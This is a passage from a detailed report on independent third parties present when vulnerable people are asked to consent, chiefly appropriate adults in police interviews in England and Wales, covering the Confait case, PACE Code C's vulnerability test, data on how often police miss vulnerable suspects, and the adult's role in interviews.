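# Independent third parties present when vulnerable people are asked to consent

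## What the third party is for and where the role came from

When police officers, doctors or researchers want a vulnerable person to agree to something, the law or an institution's own rules sometimes require an independent person to be present. In England and Wales, a child under arrest gets an appropriate adult, often a parent or a social worker. In the United States, a patient asked to join a clinical trial may have a consent monitor, and someone offering a kidney to a relative has a donor advocate. These roles developed under different laws, but the arrangement is much the same. An asker (a detective, a surgeon, a researcher, lately perhaps a chatbot) wants a person's agreement, and a third party is there to protect that person.

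The English version goes back to a murder investigation in south London.

### The Confait case

On 22 April 1972 firefighters found the body of Maxwell Confait in a burning house in Lewisham. Within days the police arrested three youths. *Interpreting and Reframing the Appropriate Adult Safeguard* (Dehaghani, 2021) describes them as an 18-year-old whom the authorities classed as "mentally subnormal" and two boys of 14 and 15, one with educational difficulties and the other with English as a second language. *There to help* (Bath, Bhardwa and colleagues, 2015), a review by the National Appropriate Adult Network for the Home Secretary, reports that officers questioned them with no parent or other responsible adult present and did not tell them of their right to legal advice. After long interviews all three confessed to starting the fire, and two of them, Colin Lattimore and Ronald Leighton,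 also confessed to the killing.

In November 1972 a jury convicted Leighton of murder, Lattimore of manslaughter on the grounds of diminished responsibility, and both of them, with Ahmet Salih, of arson. The Court of Appeal quashed all the convictions in October 1975 because of scientific evidence. The government then appointed Sir Henry Fisher, a former High Court judge, to find out how the case had come to trial. The Home Secretary summarised Fisher's report for Parliament in December 1977 (Hansard, 1977). Fisher criticised the police for interviewing the youths without their parents and for breaching the Judges' Rules, the guidance on questioning that judges first drew up in 1912. He rejected the youths' claim that officers had assaulted them.

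Fisher also accepted much of the confessions, finding that, on the balance of probabilities, all three had taken part in the arson, and Leighton and Salih in the killing. He was wrong, because Confait had died before midday on 21 April, hours earlier than Fisher had thought possible. The Attorney-General told the Commons this in August 1980, in a written answer in Hansard, and added that with that evidence Fisher would not have held any of the three responsible for the death or the fire. The confessions had persuaded an experienced judge even though the Court of Appeal had quashed the convictions two years earlier. The youths' own counsel had not alleged at the inquiry that the police made up the admissions. If a false confession is that hard to undo later, there is a good case for having the protection in place during the interview.

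Some protection already existed on paper. Directions attached to the Judges' Rules told officers to interview children in the presence of a parent or another adult from outside the police "as far as practicable". By June 1978 a similar direction covered people whom the police recognised as "mentally handicapped", the term used at the time, as a minister explained in Hansard. Christopher Price, the local MP, told the Commons that Fisher's most shattering finding was that nobody, including eminent barristers and judges, understood what the Judges' Rules meant (Hansard, 1978). The directions were still only guidance in 1981, when an MP asked the government to make them binding on the police (Hansard, 1981). He raised the case of John Cheeseman, a man with a mental age of 10 who had confessed to two murders without a parent present and was then acquitted at Liverpool Crown Court.

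By then a larger body, the Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure, had reported. Both Dehaghani and Bath and colleagues trace the Commission to the Fisher inquiry, but the dates make that slightly doubtful. The Prime Minister announced the Commission in June 1977, six months before Fisher's report came out, although Price said that the Home Office had held a private copy since March. The Commission itself (1981) named the Confait case as one of several sources of unease, along with rising crime and a long quarrel over police powers.

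The Commission considered giving every suspect an independent observer but decided against it. Using solicitors could cost £30 million a year. Anyone else would need to be available day and night, keep records good enough for a trial a year later, and do a tedious job in unpleasant surroundings. The commissioners also doubted that the public would go on believing such people were independent. For children and mentally handicapped suspects, they kept the existing idea of having an adult present and made the rules stricter. Police could question these suspects without an adult only if waiting would risk harm to people or serious damage to property, and a child could not waive the adult's presence. The adult was "to befriend, advise and assist them to make their decisions". The commissioners had evidence that parents are not always supportive, and they conceded that a parent's presence might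 not cure a child's suggestibility, meaning the tendency to accept as true whatever a questioner implies.

Parliament passed the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, known as PACE, in 1984, and it came into force in 1986. The duty to call an appropriate adult is in Code C, the Act's code of practice on detention and questioning. For adult suspects, the Act itself contains no such duty. An officer who fails to call an appropriate adult therefore faces no civil or criminal penalty under PACE, and the suspect's remedy is to ask a judge to exclude the evidence. Dehaghani concludes from this that the role mainly protects the evidence, and only secondarily the suspect's own interests.

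The history mostly supports the view that the role exists to make evidence reliable. A minority of the commissioners wanted courts to exclude any statement that police took in breach of the special rules, simply because these suspects are vulnerable. The majority disagreed, and their primary reason for protecting these suspects was suggestibility, which can make statements untrue. Until 2018, Code C did not mention the suspect's rights when it described the appropriate adult's purpose. However, the Commission also held that a parent has a right to be with a child in trouble, which has nothing to do with evidence. In most interviews, protecting the evidence and supporting the suspect require the same behaviour. But the first can be achieved without the second, as when a guilty suspect turns down a lawyer without understanding the consequences and then confesses truthfully. His confession is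 reliable evidence, but nobody has helped him decide whether to have a lawyer.

### What makes agreement valid

Whether someone has had that help depends on what counts as a proper decision. Medical ethics has the most developed answer, which is that consent is valid if the person has capacity, understands what they are consenting to, and consents voluntarily. These conditions also apply reasonably well in the police station.

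Capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a choice. It depends partly on age. Viljoen and Roesch (2005), in *Competence to waive interrogation rights*, cite brain-imaging evidence that frontal structures keep developing until early adulthood, and suggest that adolescents may not yet have the abilities they need to follow legal proceedings. But vulnerable people do not necessarily lack capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, adults in England and Wales are presumed to have capacity, and they have a right to support in making decisions and a right to make unwise ones. Bath and colleagues point out that this presumption also applies to suspects whom the police treat as mentally vulnerable. The third party therefore usually sits beside someone who can decide but may need help.

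Understanding means that the person has grasped this particular request. Someone with full capacity can still fail to understand it because the explanation was bad or the words were unfamiliar. The Royal Commission looked at American studies of why so few suspects asked for a lawyer after police had read them their rights. The researchers attributed much of this to suspects not understanding what the warnings meant or what would happen if they gave up their rights.

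A choice is voluntary when coercion, manipulation or undue pressure did not produce it. Persuasion is compatible with voluntariness because it gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves. An officer who truthfully tells a suspect that a camera filmed him at the scene, and asks him to explain, is persuading him. If the officer lies about the film, he is manipulating the suspect, who is now reasoning from a false belief. If the officer threatens to arrest the suspect's mother unless the suspect signs, he is coercing him.

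It is hard to define which tactics police should be forbidden to use when questioning suspects. The Royal Commission took it for granted that violence and threats of violence must be banned, but gave up on defining bluff, which could mean only outright lies about the evidence or could also include withholding something, whether on purpose or by accident. The commissioners also saw no point in forbidding officers to offer bail in return for a confession, because people in custody often assume, without being told, that confessing will get them out sooner.

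Under the Judges' Rules, a statement was voluntary if the suspect had not made it from "fear of prejudice or hope of advantage" held out by someone in authority, or because of oppression. Judges described oppression as questioning that affects a suspect's mind until "his will crumbles" and he speaks when he would otherwise have stayed silent. The Commission's research suggested that being in custody does this to many suspects, even when no officer breaks a rule. The commissioners wrote that "legal and psychological 'voluntariness' do not match" and proposed replacing the legal test of voluntariness with rules on the conditions of the interview, such as its length, its timing and who is present. McBarnet (1981), in *Royal Commission and the Judges' Rules*, criticised their position on interrogation soon afterwards.

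A choice can also fail to be voluntary when nobody has threatened or deceived the person making it. Besides suggestibility, psychologists describe compliance, which is going along with a request without accepting it, perhaps to please the questioner or to end the questioning sooner. A compliant person may understand every word and still say yes. *PACE Code C 2023 (accessible)* (2023), the version in force from December 2023, includes both suggestibility and compliance among the signs that an adult suspect may need an appropriate adult.

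### What a suspect agrees to

A suspect makes a series of smaller choices about the interview rather than signing one consent form for all of it, and he may not recognise some of them as choices.

A suspect can do without a lawyer. The Royal Commission insisted that this decision was the suspect's, and that police should record a waiver and invite him to sign it. Because of the cost, it did not recommend that a solicitor be present when he waived. In the research it had, all from before PACE, about one suspect in ten asked for a solicitor, and the police refused a third of those requests. In one American scheme, volunteer lawyers were available around the clock for a year, and 7 per cent of some 15,000 arrested people asked for one.

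He can also answer questions when the law lets him stay silent, and he can cooperate with fingerprinting, photographs, DNA sampling and searches, or at least go through them knowing what they are. According to the Youth Justice Legal Centre's note *Guidance for appropriate adults* (2025), the Home Office's guidance for people supporting a child also covers voluntary interviews and strip searches.

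Consent in police custody differs from consent to surgery or research. A patient's consent gives the surgeon a permission she did not have before, and she has to stop if he refuses. The police already have the power to hold a suspect and question him, and by agreeing he gives up a protection. If he declines to answer, Code C allows officers to keep asking, he stays in the cell, and a court may later hold his silence against him. Some procedures can go ahead without his agreement.

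The aims of the person asking also differ. A surgeon generally wants the patient to do well and has a duty to explain the risks. Medical researchers have more mixed aims because they need participants, but a participant can leave a study at any time. A detective may be collecting evidence to convict the suspect he is interviewing, and need not disclose all of it beforehand. The Nuffield Foundation (2026), in a study of children in police custody, called detention "adversarial and inherently coercive", while noting that many officers go to considerable lengths to treat children humanely. If that is right, a third party in a police station cannot make the suspect's choice fully voluntary and can at best reduce the pressure somewhat.

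### Four things a third party can do

Across all these settings a third party has four ways to help.

The third party can explain the decision in plain words. This helps the person understand it and can also help them meet the threshold for capacity, because someone who could not weigh a decision alone can sometimes do so after such an explanation.

A third party can help keep consent voluntary by watching the person who asks for it. An officer or a researcher may behave better in front of a witness, and the witness can report what they saw. Under Code C, an appropriate adult who thinks the police are acting unfairly should tell an officer of at least inspector rank. Watching does little against pressure that comes from the situation itself. A suspect may agree to everything in the hope of going home, even in a polite interview where the third party sees nothing wrong.

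Third parties can speak for the person. This helps with capacity when the person has difficulty communicating a choice, and with voluntariness when the person would rather refuse but will not say so. But third parties have also done damage by speaking. The Royal Commission collected cases in which someone on the suspect's own side pressed him to talk. A father told his son, in front of a police officer, to put his cards on the table, and said, "If you did not hit him they cannot hang you". A social worker told a juvenile that honesty was always the best policy. Courts objected to both, though an earlier court had not objected when a mother advised two boys that they had better tell the truth. A relative who urges a suspect to cooperate in effect joins the police in asking, and the suspect probably trusts the relative more than the police.

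The role of advocate also conflicts with the role of observer. This was one of the Commission's reasons for not using solicitors as monitors. A solicitor acts for the client, so nobody will treat the solicitor as a neutral witness in a dispute over what the client said or did.

Finally, they can stop the procedure. A veto can serve all three conditions, since it works whatever has gone wrong. It matters most for capacity, because more explanation will not help a person who cannot weigh the decision that day. Most third parties can only advise, so the asker can carry on despite their warnings or objections. A veto also carries the risk of a false alarm, where the third party blocks something that was in the person's interest. A false alarm may mean a longer wait in a cell for a suspect, but a woman who wants to give her brother a kidney could lose him.

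| Third party | Who appoints them | When they attend | Can they stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate adult (England and Wales) | The police call one: a parent, relative or carer where possible, otherwise a social worker, volunteer or other adult independent of the force | When police explain the suspect's rights, at interview, for searches and samples, at charge | No. They can object to an inspector, and the police can remove an adult who unreasonably obstructs the interview |
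| Consent monitor (mainly US research) | Usually the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve research on people before it starts | The conversation in which a researcher asks someone to join a study | Depends on the study's rules; the IRB itself can suspend the research |
| Research subject advocate (US) | The federally funded clinical research centre where the study takes place | Mostly while researchers plan and run the study, sometimes at the consent conversation | Usually not; they advise the researchers and the IRB |
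| Mental health advocate (England) | An advocacy service under contract to the local authority | During detention or compulsory treatment, in private or at meetings with clinicians | No |
| Living donor advocate (US) | The transplant hospital, from outside the recipient's medical team | While the hospital assesses the donor, and through the donation | Differs by hospital; some treat the advocate's objection as final |

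Only the mental health advocate regularly comes from a body with no stake in whether the person consents. In the other rows, the institution seeking consent, or a committee close to it, usually picks the third party or at least calls them in.

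## How it is decided who gets a third party

An institution can decide who gets a third party in three ways. It can provide one automatically to everyone in some group, such as children. It can ask an official to judge whether a particular person needs one. Or it can leave the choice to the person, who either has to ask for a third party or has the chance to turn one down. Police stations in England and Wales use all three methods. Children get a third party automatically, an officer judges whether an adult needs one, and suspects get a lawyer if they ask.

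For children, the decision depends on age and leaves little room for argument. Under Code C, police must treat anyone who appears to be under 18 as a child unless they have clear evidence otherwise, and local youth offending teams have a legal duty to provide the appropriate adult. Age is a crude measure, since a bewildered 18-year-old may not get the help that a streetwise 17-year-old would, but officers mostly apply the rule. According to the Home Office's *Police custody and pre-charge bail, year ending March 2025* (2026), police called an appropriate adult for 96 per cent of children in custody, and one attended for 87 per cent. Different groups of forces supplied the two figures, so the gap between them may not mean much.

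### The test for adults

Until the end of July 2018, an adult suspect qualified by having any mental disorder at all, or by being in a mental state that might stop them understanding the significance of questions and answers. The government then replaced this with a functional test, which depends on how a person copes with the police and not only on a diagnosis. Under *PACE Code C 2023 (accessible)*, an adult is vulnerable if, because of a mental health condition or disorder, at least one of these applies:

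- they may have difficulty understanding the full implications of their arrest, detention, voluntary interview or rights, or communicating about them;
- they do not appear to understand the significance of what officers tell them or ask them, or of their own replies;
- they seem particularly prone to confusion, to giving unreliable or incriminating information without meaning to, or to going along with what others suggest.

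An officer who has "any reason to suspect" that a person is vulnerable must treat them as vulnerable unless clear evidence dispels the suspicion. The officer must also make reasonable enquiries, for example with relatives or health staff, and record the result. Being drunk or on drugs does not by itself count as being vulnerable, and the officer should reassess the person once they are sober.

The wording is unclear about people with no diagnosis. The definition requires a mental health condition or disorder. A guidance note adds that someone without a known condition may still be vulnerable, but the notes are not formally part of the Code. A recently bereaved man who would agree to anything might or might not count as vulnerable. Dehaghani (2021), in *Interrogating vulnerability*, considers the 2018 wording a marked improvement but objects that it still treats vulnerability mainly as a defect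 in the individual.

For a suspect in detention, the custody officer applies the test. The custody officer is normally a sergeant, is responsible for detainees' welfare and is separate from the investigation. A suspect who attends a voluntary interview without being under arrest has no custody officer, so the investigating officer decides.

### A police officer decides whether to call the witness

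An appropriate adult also watches the police, so an officer who applies the test is deciding whether someone will observe their colleagues. In a voluntary interview, the officer may be deciding whether someone will observe their own questioning. Calling an appropriate adult also takes time and money.

For *He's Just Not That Vulnerable* (2016), Dehaghani watched officers book suspects into one large English custody suite over the winter of 2014–15 and then interviewed 15 custody officers. At that time, officers had to call an appropriate adult for a suspect with any mental disorder. Eight of the 15 nevertheless said that depression alone was not enough reason to call one. Ten said that schizophrenia was not necessarily enough reason, and one of them saw no need if the person was not having an episode. Another officer's reaction to suspects who reported anxiety and depression was, "No you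 haven't, you're just struggling with life like most people do".

In one case Dehaghani observed, a man arrested for criminal damage said he was anxious, had fits at night and had bipolar disorder. The custody officer consulted a healthcare professional, who was happy to do without an appropriate adult "if you're happy", and none attended.

*Custody officers, Code C and constructing vulnerability* (Dehaghani, 2017), which draws on the same interviews, reports that none of the 15 officers gave the Code's definition when asked what "mentally vulnerable" meant. They mostly considered whether the suspect understood what was going on. Some also considered the suspect's experience of custody. One officer had not called anyone for a man with schizophrenia because the man had been through custody many times before, though a suspect who knows the routine can still say whatever he thinks will get him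 home.

The study covered a single custody suite, where officers did pay some attention to rules. One said that the force's rule book required an appropriate adult for anyone on the autistic spectrum, however mildly affected, so they would get one, although not all his colleagues knew this. Officers also pointed out that they were not mental health practitioners. Some medical researchers avoid the problem by giving every participant a standard test of capacity, as in the CATIE schizophrenia trial. Custody officers instead have a general risk assessment, much of it about illness and self-harm. Older research that Dehaghani reviews found police good at spotting the most severely disabled suspects. They are more likely to miss people who talk fluently and seem normal.

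Mistakes are also unlikely to come to light. If the officer decides that a suspect is not vulnerable, no appropriate adult is present to disagree, though a solicitor may. A judge can exclude the evidence only if the case reaches court, and most do not. Kent, Kemp and Bevan (2026), in *Children in Police Custody*, analysed custody records from five forces outside London and found that police took no further action against 53 per cent of adults whom they had not recorded as vulnerable. When judges consider the question, they may reason much as custody officers do. In a 1997 case that Dehaghani discusses, police interviewed a young autistic man with an IQ of 150 without an appropriate adult. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for attempted murder, apparently because he had no trouble understanding or communicating.

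### How much need the police miss

For *There to Help 3*, Bath and Dehaghani (2020) sent freedom of information requests to every police force in England and Wales. For the year to March 2019, they estimated that police detained adults 831,176 times and recorded a need for an appropriate adult in 6.2 per cent of those detentions. They also estimated that police held 153,470 voluntary interviews with adults and recorded a need in 3.5 per cent. Together, these percentages amount to 56,904 cases of recorded need.

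How bad this is depends on how many suspects needed a third party. The highest benchmark is 39 per cent, the share of adults in custody whom the psychiatrists McKinnon and Grubin found to have a mental disorder in clinical interviews. Bath and Dehaghani also use a lower figure of 22 per cent, and the 2015 review by Bath and colleagues estimated 11 per cent.

| Assumed share of adult suspects in need | Cases in 2018/19 | Share of those cases that police recorded |
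|---|---|---|
| 39% (any mental disorder) | 384,000 | 15% |
| 22% | 217,000 | 26% |
| 11% (2015 estimate) | 108,000 | 53% |

Bath and Dehaghani give 384,012 as their upper estimate of *unrecorded* need, but that figure includes the cases that police recorded. Without those cases, the estimate is about 327,000.

The top row probably exaggerates the failure. A man with a well-controlled phobia has a disorder, but if he can follow every question and stand up for himself, he does not need a third party under the functional test. In the same clinical research, 25.6 per cent of detainees had psychosis, major depression or an intellectual disability, or lacked the capacity to consent to the researchers' questionnaire. That group is closer to the one the Code covers, though it leaves out highly suggestible people who have no diagnosis. The benchmark also comes from detainees, and people who attend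 voluntarily may be healthier. When Bath and Dehaghani wrote, no study had measured how many adults meet the Code's own definition. The police were probably missing at least half of those in need, but the data do not support a much more precise estimate.

However, for the first four months of that year any disorder did qualify a suspect for a third party, so 39 per cent was roughly the right legal benchmark for that period. The recorded rate hardly changed when the government dropped this automatic rule in the summer of 2018, falling by 0.4 percentage points in custody and rising by 0.6 in voluntary interviews. A plausible explanation is that officers had already been using their own test of understanding, as they had told Dehaghani three years earlier.

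The variation between forces is harder to excuse. In custody the recorded rate ranged from 0.1 per cent in one force to 25.2 per cent in another, and suspects surely do not differ that much between forces. One force's monthly rate fell from 39 to 13 per cent within the year, which Bath and Dehaghani attribute to court decisions, access to appropriate adults and the local interpretation of the new Code. The 2015 review found police about five times more likely to identify vulnerability and secure an appropriate adult where an organised scheme could supply one, so officers seem to identify more need when they can easily meet it.

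More recent figures look better, but the Home Office has changed how forces count and warns against comparisons with earlier years. In its release for the year to March 2025, police recorded about 10 per cent of adult detainees as vulnerable, which is just under the 2015 estimate of need and about a quarter of the 39 per cent. Police called an appropriate adult for 87 per cent of these detainees, and one attended for 81 per cent, though the two figures again come from different sets of forces. The Home Office also counts a detainee as vulnerable whenever police called an appropriate adult, even if nobody had recorded any vulnerability, so the figures may overstate how consistently police call one for vulnerable detainees.

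Police still record a need for an appropriate adult less often in voluntary interviews than in custody. *Voluntary Interviews* (Bath, 2023) estimates that police carried out 145,000 of these interviews in 2022/23, about a fifth with children, and recorded a need for 4.8 per cent of the adults, around half the rate in custody. Some of the gap may be because the cases are less serious, but a lower rate is also to be expected when the interviewer decides who needs an appropriate adult. Other bodies question suspects under the same rules with even less scrutiny. The Department for Work and Pensions reported about 32,000 fraud investigations in 2018/19 and could not tell Bath and Dehaghani how many had involved an appropriate adult.

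Even if the police called the right number of appropriate adults, they could be calling them for the wrong people. In the 2022/23 records that Kent and colleagues analysed, officers had marked 6 per cent of adults as vulnerable. Of the remaining 61,000 or so, 44.3 per cent had a mental health flag. A flag is not a diagnosis, so many of these people may have coped well. Learning disability is more worrying because it directly affects understanding. Only one force supplied data on that flag, which appeared for 35.4 per cent of adults marked as vulnerable and 2.7 per cent of the others. Because the others were far more numerous, roughly 250 people with a learning disability flag had been marked as vulnerable and 450 had not.

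### Asking for help, or having to refuse it

A suspect gets a lawyer by asking for one, and the advice is free. Kent and colleagues found that 62.1 per cent of ordinary adult suspects asked for a lawyer, compared with 86.9 per cent of vulnerable adults. Appropriate adults may account for some of this difference, as the researchers suspect that trained ones recommend a lawyer more often than relatives do.

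Some suspects who declined a lawyer presumably had good reasons. But the research that Dehaghani reviews in *Interrogating vulnerability* found suspects who thought a lawyer would delay their release, and innocent people who thought they had nothing to hide or that asking for a lawyer would make them look guilty. Some officers read out the rights too quickly or left things out. With an opt-in system, officials don't have to decide who is vulnerable, but the person seeking consent usually still controls how the offer is presented.

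Staff in English psychiatric hospitals must tell detained patients that they can have an independent mental health advocate, who helps them understand and challenge decisions about their care. In general, the patient or someone close to them then has to ask for one. Patients who are too ill, sedated or frightened to ask may need an advocate most. The staff who explain the service are also sometimes the people whose decisions the advocate would question.

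Parliament changed this in the Mental Health Act 2025, which received Royal Assent in December 2025. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) describes the new arrangement as an opt-out system. Hospital managers will have to notify the local advocacy service of each eligible patient. For a detained patient, the service must then arrange for an advocate to visit, if possible, and find out whether the patient has the capacity to decide about having help. Patients who have capacity decide for themselves, and for those who don't, the advocate considers whether help would be in their best interests. This differs a little from an ordinary opt-out because only the visit is automatic, not the help.

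The Act also gives access to advocates to informal patients, who are in hospital for a mental disorder but not detained. The law in Wales already covered them. Hospitals must tell these patients about the service in speech and in writing, and must notify the service about them. NHS Providers' *The Mental Health Act 2025* (2026) explains that informal patients will have to opt in, so the notification does not automatically lead to a visit. Parliament presumably thought them less exposed, but an informal patient can also agree to treatment because she fears that staff will detain her if she refuses.

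These provisions have yet to take effect. Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025* lists the sections that came into force in February 2026, which mostly concern tribunals, conditional discharge and prisoners. The advocacy changes are not among them and await regulations. NHS Providers expects the first significant reforms in 2028 and the whole Act to take eight to ten years, with no extra money so far. *The UK Mental Health Act 2025*, an overview by the law firm Kennedys, puts the first major phase in 2027. In mid-2026, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* still had no timetable.

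### When everyone is at a disadvantage

All the rules for adults assume that some people need a third party and most do not. Dehaghani disputes this in *Interrogating vulnerability*. Drawing on the legal theorist Martha Fineman, she argues that everyone is vulnerable and that people differ in their resilience, which custody wears down. A suspect is cut off from family, cannot choose when to eat or go outside, and does not know how long detention will last. He also faces legal language that the police know better than he does. She cites a man who agreed that he had hit a car's wing mirror "recklessly" because he thought the word meant "accidentally", and so admitted to criminal damage.

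If vulnerability depends on the gap between the person and the asker, the functional test is flawed because it compares the person with other people. An officer can tell that one suspect is more confused than most, but the man with the wing mirror was probably no more confused than most. He would not have known to ask for help either, because he thought he had understood the question. The same problem would arise with any asker, human or machine, who could outmanoeuvre nearly everybody.

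That leaves a rule based on the situation, under which, for example, everyone the police detain gets a third party. This would be expensive. Police in England and Wales detained adults about 880,000 times in the year to March 2025 and recorded 10 per cent as vulnerable, so universal provision would require roughly ten times as many appropriate adults as are needed now. Letting people opt out would reduce the cost, but suspects who want to go home may refuse an appropriate adult for the same bad reasons that others refuse a lawyer. Who asks them would then matter a good deal. Under the new Mental Health Act, detained patients will be able to tell the advocate, instead of the hospital, whether they want help.

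## Appropriate adults in police interviews

Once a custody officer decides that a suspect needs an appropriate adult, the officer must get one to the police station "as soon as practicable". *PACE Code C 2023 (accessible)* also requires the officer to explain the decision to the suspect, describe what an appropriate adult does, and say that the two can talk in private at any time. When the adult arrives, the officer goes through the suspect's rights again with both of them present and gives the adult a copy of the written notice.

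The appropriate adult can ask for a solicitor even if the suspect has turned one down, but nobody can make the suspect see the solicitor. For a voluntary interview, the police must ask for the suspect's agreement in front of the appropriate adult. If the suspect is a child, a parent or guardian must agree too, so a parent can in effect refuse the interview. The police may then arrest the child, but only if an arrest is necessary. The police don't need a detained suspect's agreement to an interview, and if he refuses to leave his cell, they can interview him there.

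### Waiting for the adult to arrive

In practice, "as soon as practicable" can mean many hours. The Nuffield-funded University of Nottingham study of children in custody (2026) describes a pattern that earlier studies also found. The police tell the adult early on that they are holding the child, but arrange for the adult to come when investigators are ready to start the interview. By then the child may have spent a night in a cell.

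The official figures they quote look better. In the year to March 2025, the appropriate adult arrived with the child in 26 per cent of cases and within an hour of the police's call in another 38 per cent. An adult had arrived within six hours in 89 per cent of cases. But only 13 forces supplied these figures, and those covering London, Greater Manchester, the West Midlands and South Wales were not among them. The times are also measured from the phone call, which may come hours after the child reaches the station.

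The Metropolitan Police ran a pilot scheme to get appropriate adults to children in custody sooner. Custody officers had to phone the adult within 45 minutes of booking the child in and ask them to come within two hours. They made contact within 45 minutes of authorising detention in 138 of 199 cases. Relatives often came quickly, but when no suitable relative was available, an adult seldom arrived within two hours, and in the early morning there was sometimes nobody to send. One child spent almost four hours in handcuffs waiting for an appropriate adult.

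In Greater Manchester, the organisation that supplies appropriate adults stopped accepting calls at midnight and limited how long each adult could stay. It also preferred to send one person once, for the interview, because a child in a long detention would otherwise meet a different stranger on each shift. This practice, though considerate, leaves the child alone for most of the detention. Surrey did better, with volunteers who work around the clock and a sergeant who expected officers to identify an adult at the moment of arrest. Much of the delay elsewhere is therefore probably due to staffing.

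Even after arriving, the adult may not get to talk to the child. One mother told the researchers that she spoke to her son by phone at about five in the afternoon, and the police asked her to come at eight the next morning. She sat there while officers took his fingerprints and photographs, but understood she was not allowed to talk to him alone. The police then called her back at 10.45 for the interview. In two of the areas, staff overlooked the right to a private conversation "at any time". One co-ordinator of appropriate adults thought this right applied only while the adult was already in the custody suite, which the Code's wording does not support.

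This delay probably affects whether children take legal advice. The University of Nottingham researchers found that more children now have a lawyer, but others still decline one without understanding what a lawyer is for. An adult who meets the child just before the interview has little time to explain this. The researchers would have the police call a lawyer for every child instead of letting children choose.

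### The missing privilege

A suspect who has a solicitor normally talks to them in private before the interview. Legal privilege protects that conversation, so no court can force either of them to reveal it. Conversations with an appropriate adult are not privileged, so if a suspect tells the adult what he did, the prosecution could call the adult as a witness. A short note in Code C mentions this and adds that the suspect should always have the chance to see the solicitor without the adult.

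Bath, as chief executive of the National Appropriate Adult Network, argued in *Counsel* magazine that this wording keeps adults out of legal consultations where they would be useful. He had shadowed an appropriate adult at the interview of James, a 17-year-old in foster care who had stolen a can of beer and later threatened the shopkeeper. James had seen his legal adviser before the adult arrived. When the police showed him the CCTV footage, he agreed that he was the person on screen when his face was visible, but denied it when only the back of his head was. Bath thought that James had misunderstood his adviser's strategy and that a trained adult in the consultation could have helped him follow it. This is a single case, described by the head of an organisation that represents appropriate adults, but it does seem that a third person could have caught the mistake.

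The law protects these conversations a little more than the note implies. In a 2008 case, *A Local Authority v B*, Mr Justice Hedley held that an appropriate adult's presence does not destroy the privilege in a conversation between suspect and solicitor. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling protects. Ed Cape, a law professor whom Bath quotes, thinks it only prevents a court from forcing the adult to disclose what was said, and that little stops an adult from volunteering the information to the police. He advises solicitors to get a promise of silence from the adult first, though they could not enforce it. Kathryn Hollingsworth, another law professor, reads the judgment as forbidding voluntary disclosure too, but accepts that the consequences of a breach are very unclear. Bath doubted the courts would extend full privilege to appropriate adults, since the Supreme Court had refused it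 to accountants in 2013 by five votes to two. He wanted the Code to state plainly that the adult may attend. The 2023 version keeps the wording he criticised.

Whichever view is right, a conversation between the suspect and the adult alone remains unprotected. The adult is supposed to advise the suspect but cannot safely hear their full story, so a careful adult will steer the suspect away from the facts of the case.

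### What the adult may do in the interview

Except in urgent cases, the police may not interview a child or vulnerable adult about an offence, or ask them to sign a statement, unless the appropriate adult is present. An urgent interview needs a superintendent's authority and must stop once the police know enough to avert the danger. Paragraph 11.17 of *PACE Code C 2023 (accessible)* requires officers to tell an appropriate adult who is present at an interview that they are "not expected to act simply as an observer". The adult is there to advise the suspect, observe whether the interview is proper and fair, and help the suspect and the police understand each other.

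Under a guidance note, the adult may intervene to help the suspect understand or answer a question, but may not answer for the suspect or write out replies for him to read. The equivalent note for solicitors allows them to challenge an improper question, object to the way an officer puts it, or advise the client not to reply. The adult's note has no similar provision. An adult who thinks the questioning is unfair is supposed to tell an inspector, and it isn't obvious from the Code whether they may also interrupt.

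If the interviewer thinks the adult is preventing or unreasonably obstructing proper questions, the interviewer stops and consults a superintendent, or an inspector from outside the investigation if no superintendent is readily available. The senior officer reminds the adult of the limits of the role and hears their response before deciding whether to remove them. If the officer removes the adult, the police must find another one before continuing, unless the interview is urgent, and the officer must be able to justify the removal in court. These precautions are reasonable, but an adult who has never been in a police station may not know about them.

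Dehaghani argues that the threat of removal from the interview discourages appropriate adults from participating actively. In her view, a recent case shows that an adult who reminds a suspect of the right to legal advice may seem obstructive. The Code's examples of obstruction are answering for the suspect and supplying written replies. These are easy cases and don't guide an adult who wants to object to a leading question.

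After the interview, the adult should be able to read and sign any written record. According to Dehaghani, the adult should also be present when the police charge the suspect, take samples or review the detention. In the areas the University of Nottingham researchers studied, adults often left after a long wait and came back for the child's release, or handled the release remotely. Several children were confused about their bail conditions. Breaking those conditions makes a court more likely to lock the child up in a later case, so the researchers regard a phone call from the adult, with no lawyer present, as nowhere near enough.

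### The London tapes

*Efficacy of the Appropriate Adult Safeguard During Police Interviewing* (Medford, Gudjonsson and Pearse, 2003) was the first detailed study of what appropriate adults contribute to interviews. The researchers started from the records of suspects held at 74 Metropolitan Police charging stations in February 1997, and analysed 501 taped interviews, 365 with adults and 136 with juveniles (then defined as suspects under 17). They noted each interview's length, the number of officers, who the appropriate adult was and whether a legal representative attended, and compared interviews with and without an appropriate adult.

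The appropriate adults said little. They spoke most often to deal with legal and procedural formalities, and they made more than four times as many appropriate interventions as inappropriate ones. Yet Medford and colleagues concluded that the adult's presence "appears to have a decisive effect" on how the police and lawyers behaved.

If the presence of an appropriate adult makes officers gentler and lawyers more active, even a silent one is worth having. The effect is plausible, because people often behave better in front of a witness. But the police called appropriate adults for suspects they already considered vulnerable, not at random, so those interviews would probably have differed from the others anyway. An officer may go easier on a visibly confused man even without an appropriate adult present, and the man's lawyer may speak up more for him than for a client who can look after himself.

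The officers may have differed too, since one who follows the rules about calling an appropriate adult is likely to follow the rules about questioning. Police are probably also more careful about both when they expect a case to reach court. The juvenile comparison has a further weakness because the rules required an appropriate adult for every juvenile except in emergencies, so any interview without one was either urgent or improper.

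Some of the bias could instead hide part of the adult's good influence, because vulnerable suspects may give confused answers that lead officers to repeat themselves or suggest answers. All 501 interviews were also tape-recorded, which already provided some of the scrutiny a witness would, so any effect of the adult was in addition to that. A modest effect seems likely, but this comparison cannot establish that the effect was "decisive".

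Comparing suspects just below and just above the age limit would remove some of these problems. *Discursive manifestations of the statutory child-adult divide in police interviews with suspects* (Heini, 2020) examines the language of interviews with suspects aged 17 and 18, who differ little in maturity, though only the 17-year-olds must have an appropriate adult. Even in this comparison, officers may choose gentler words for a 17-year-old just because they know the law treats the suspect as a child.

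### When they should have spoken

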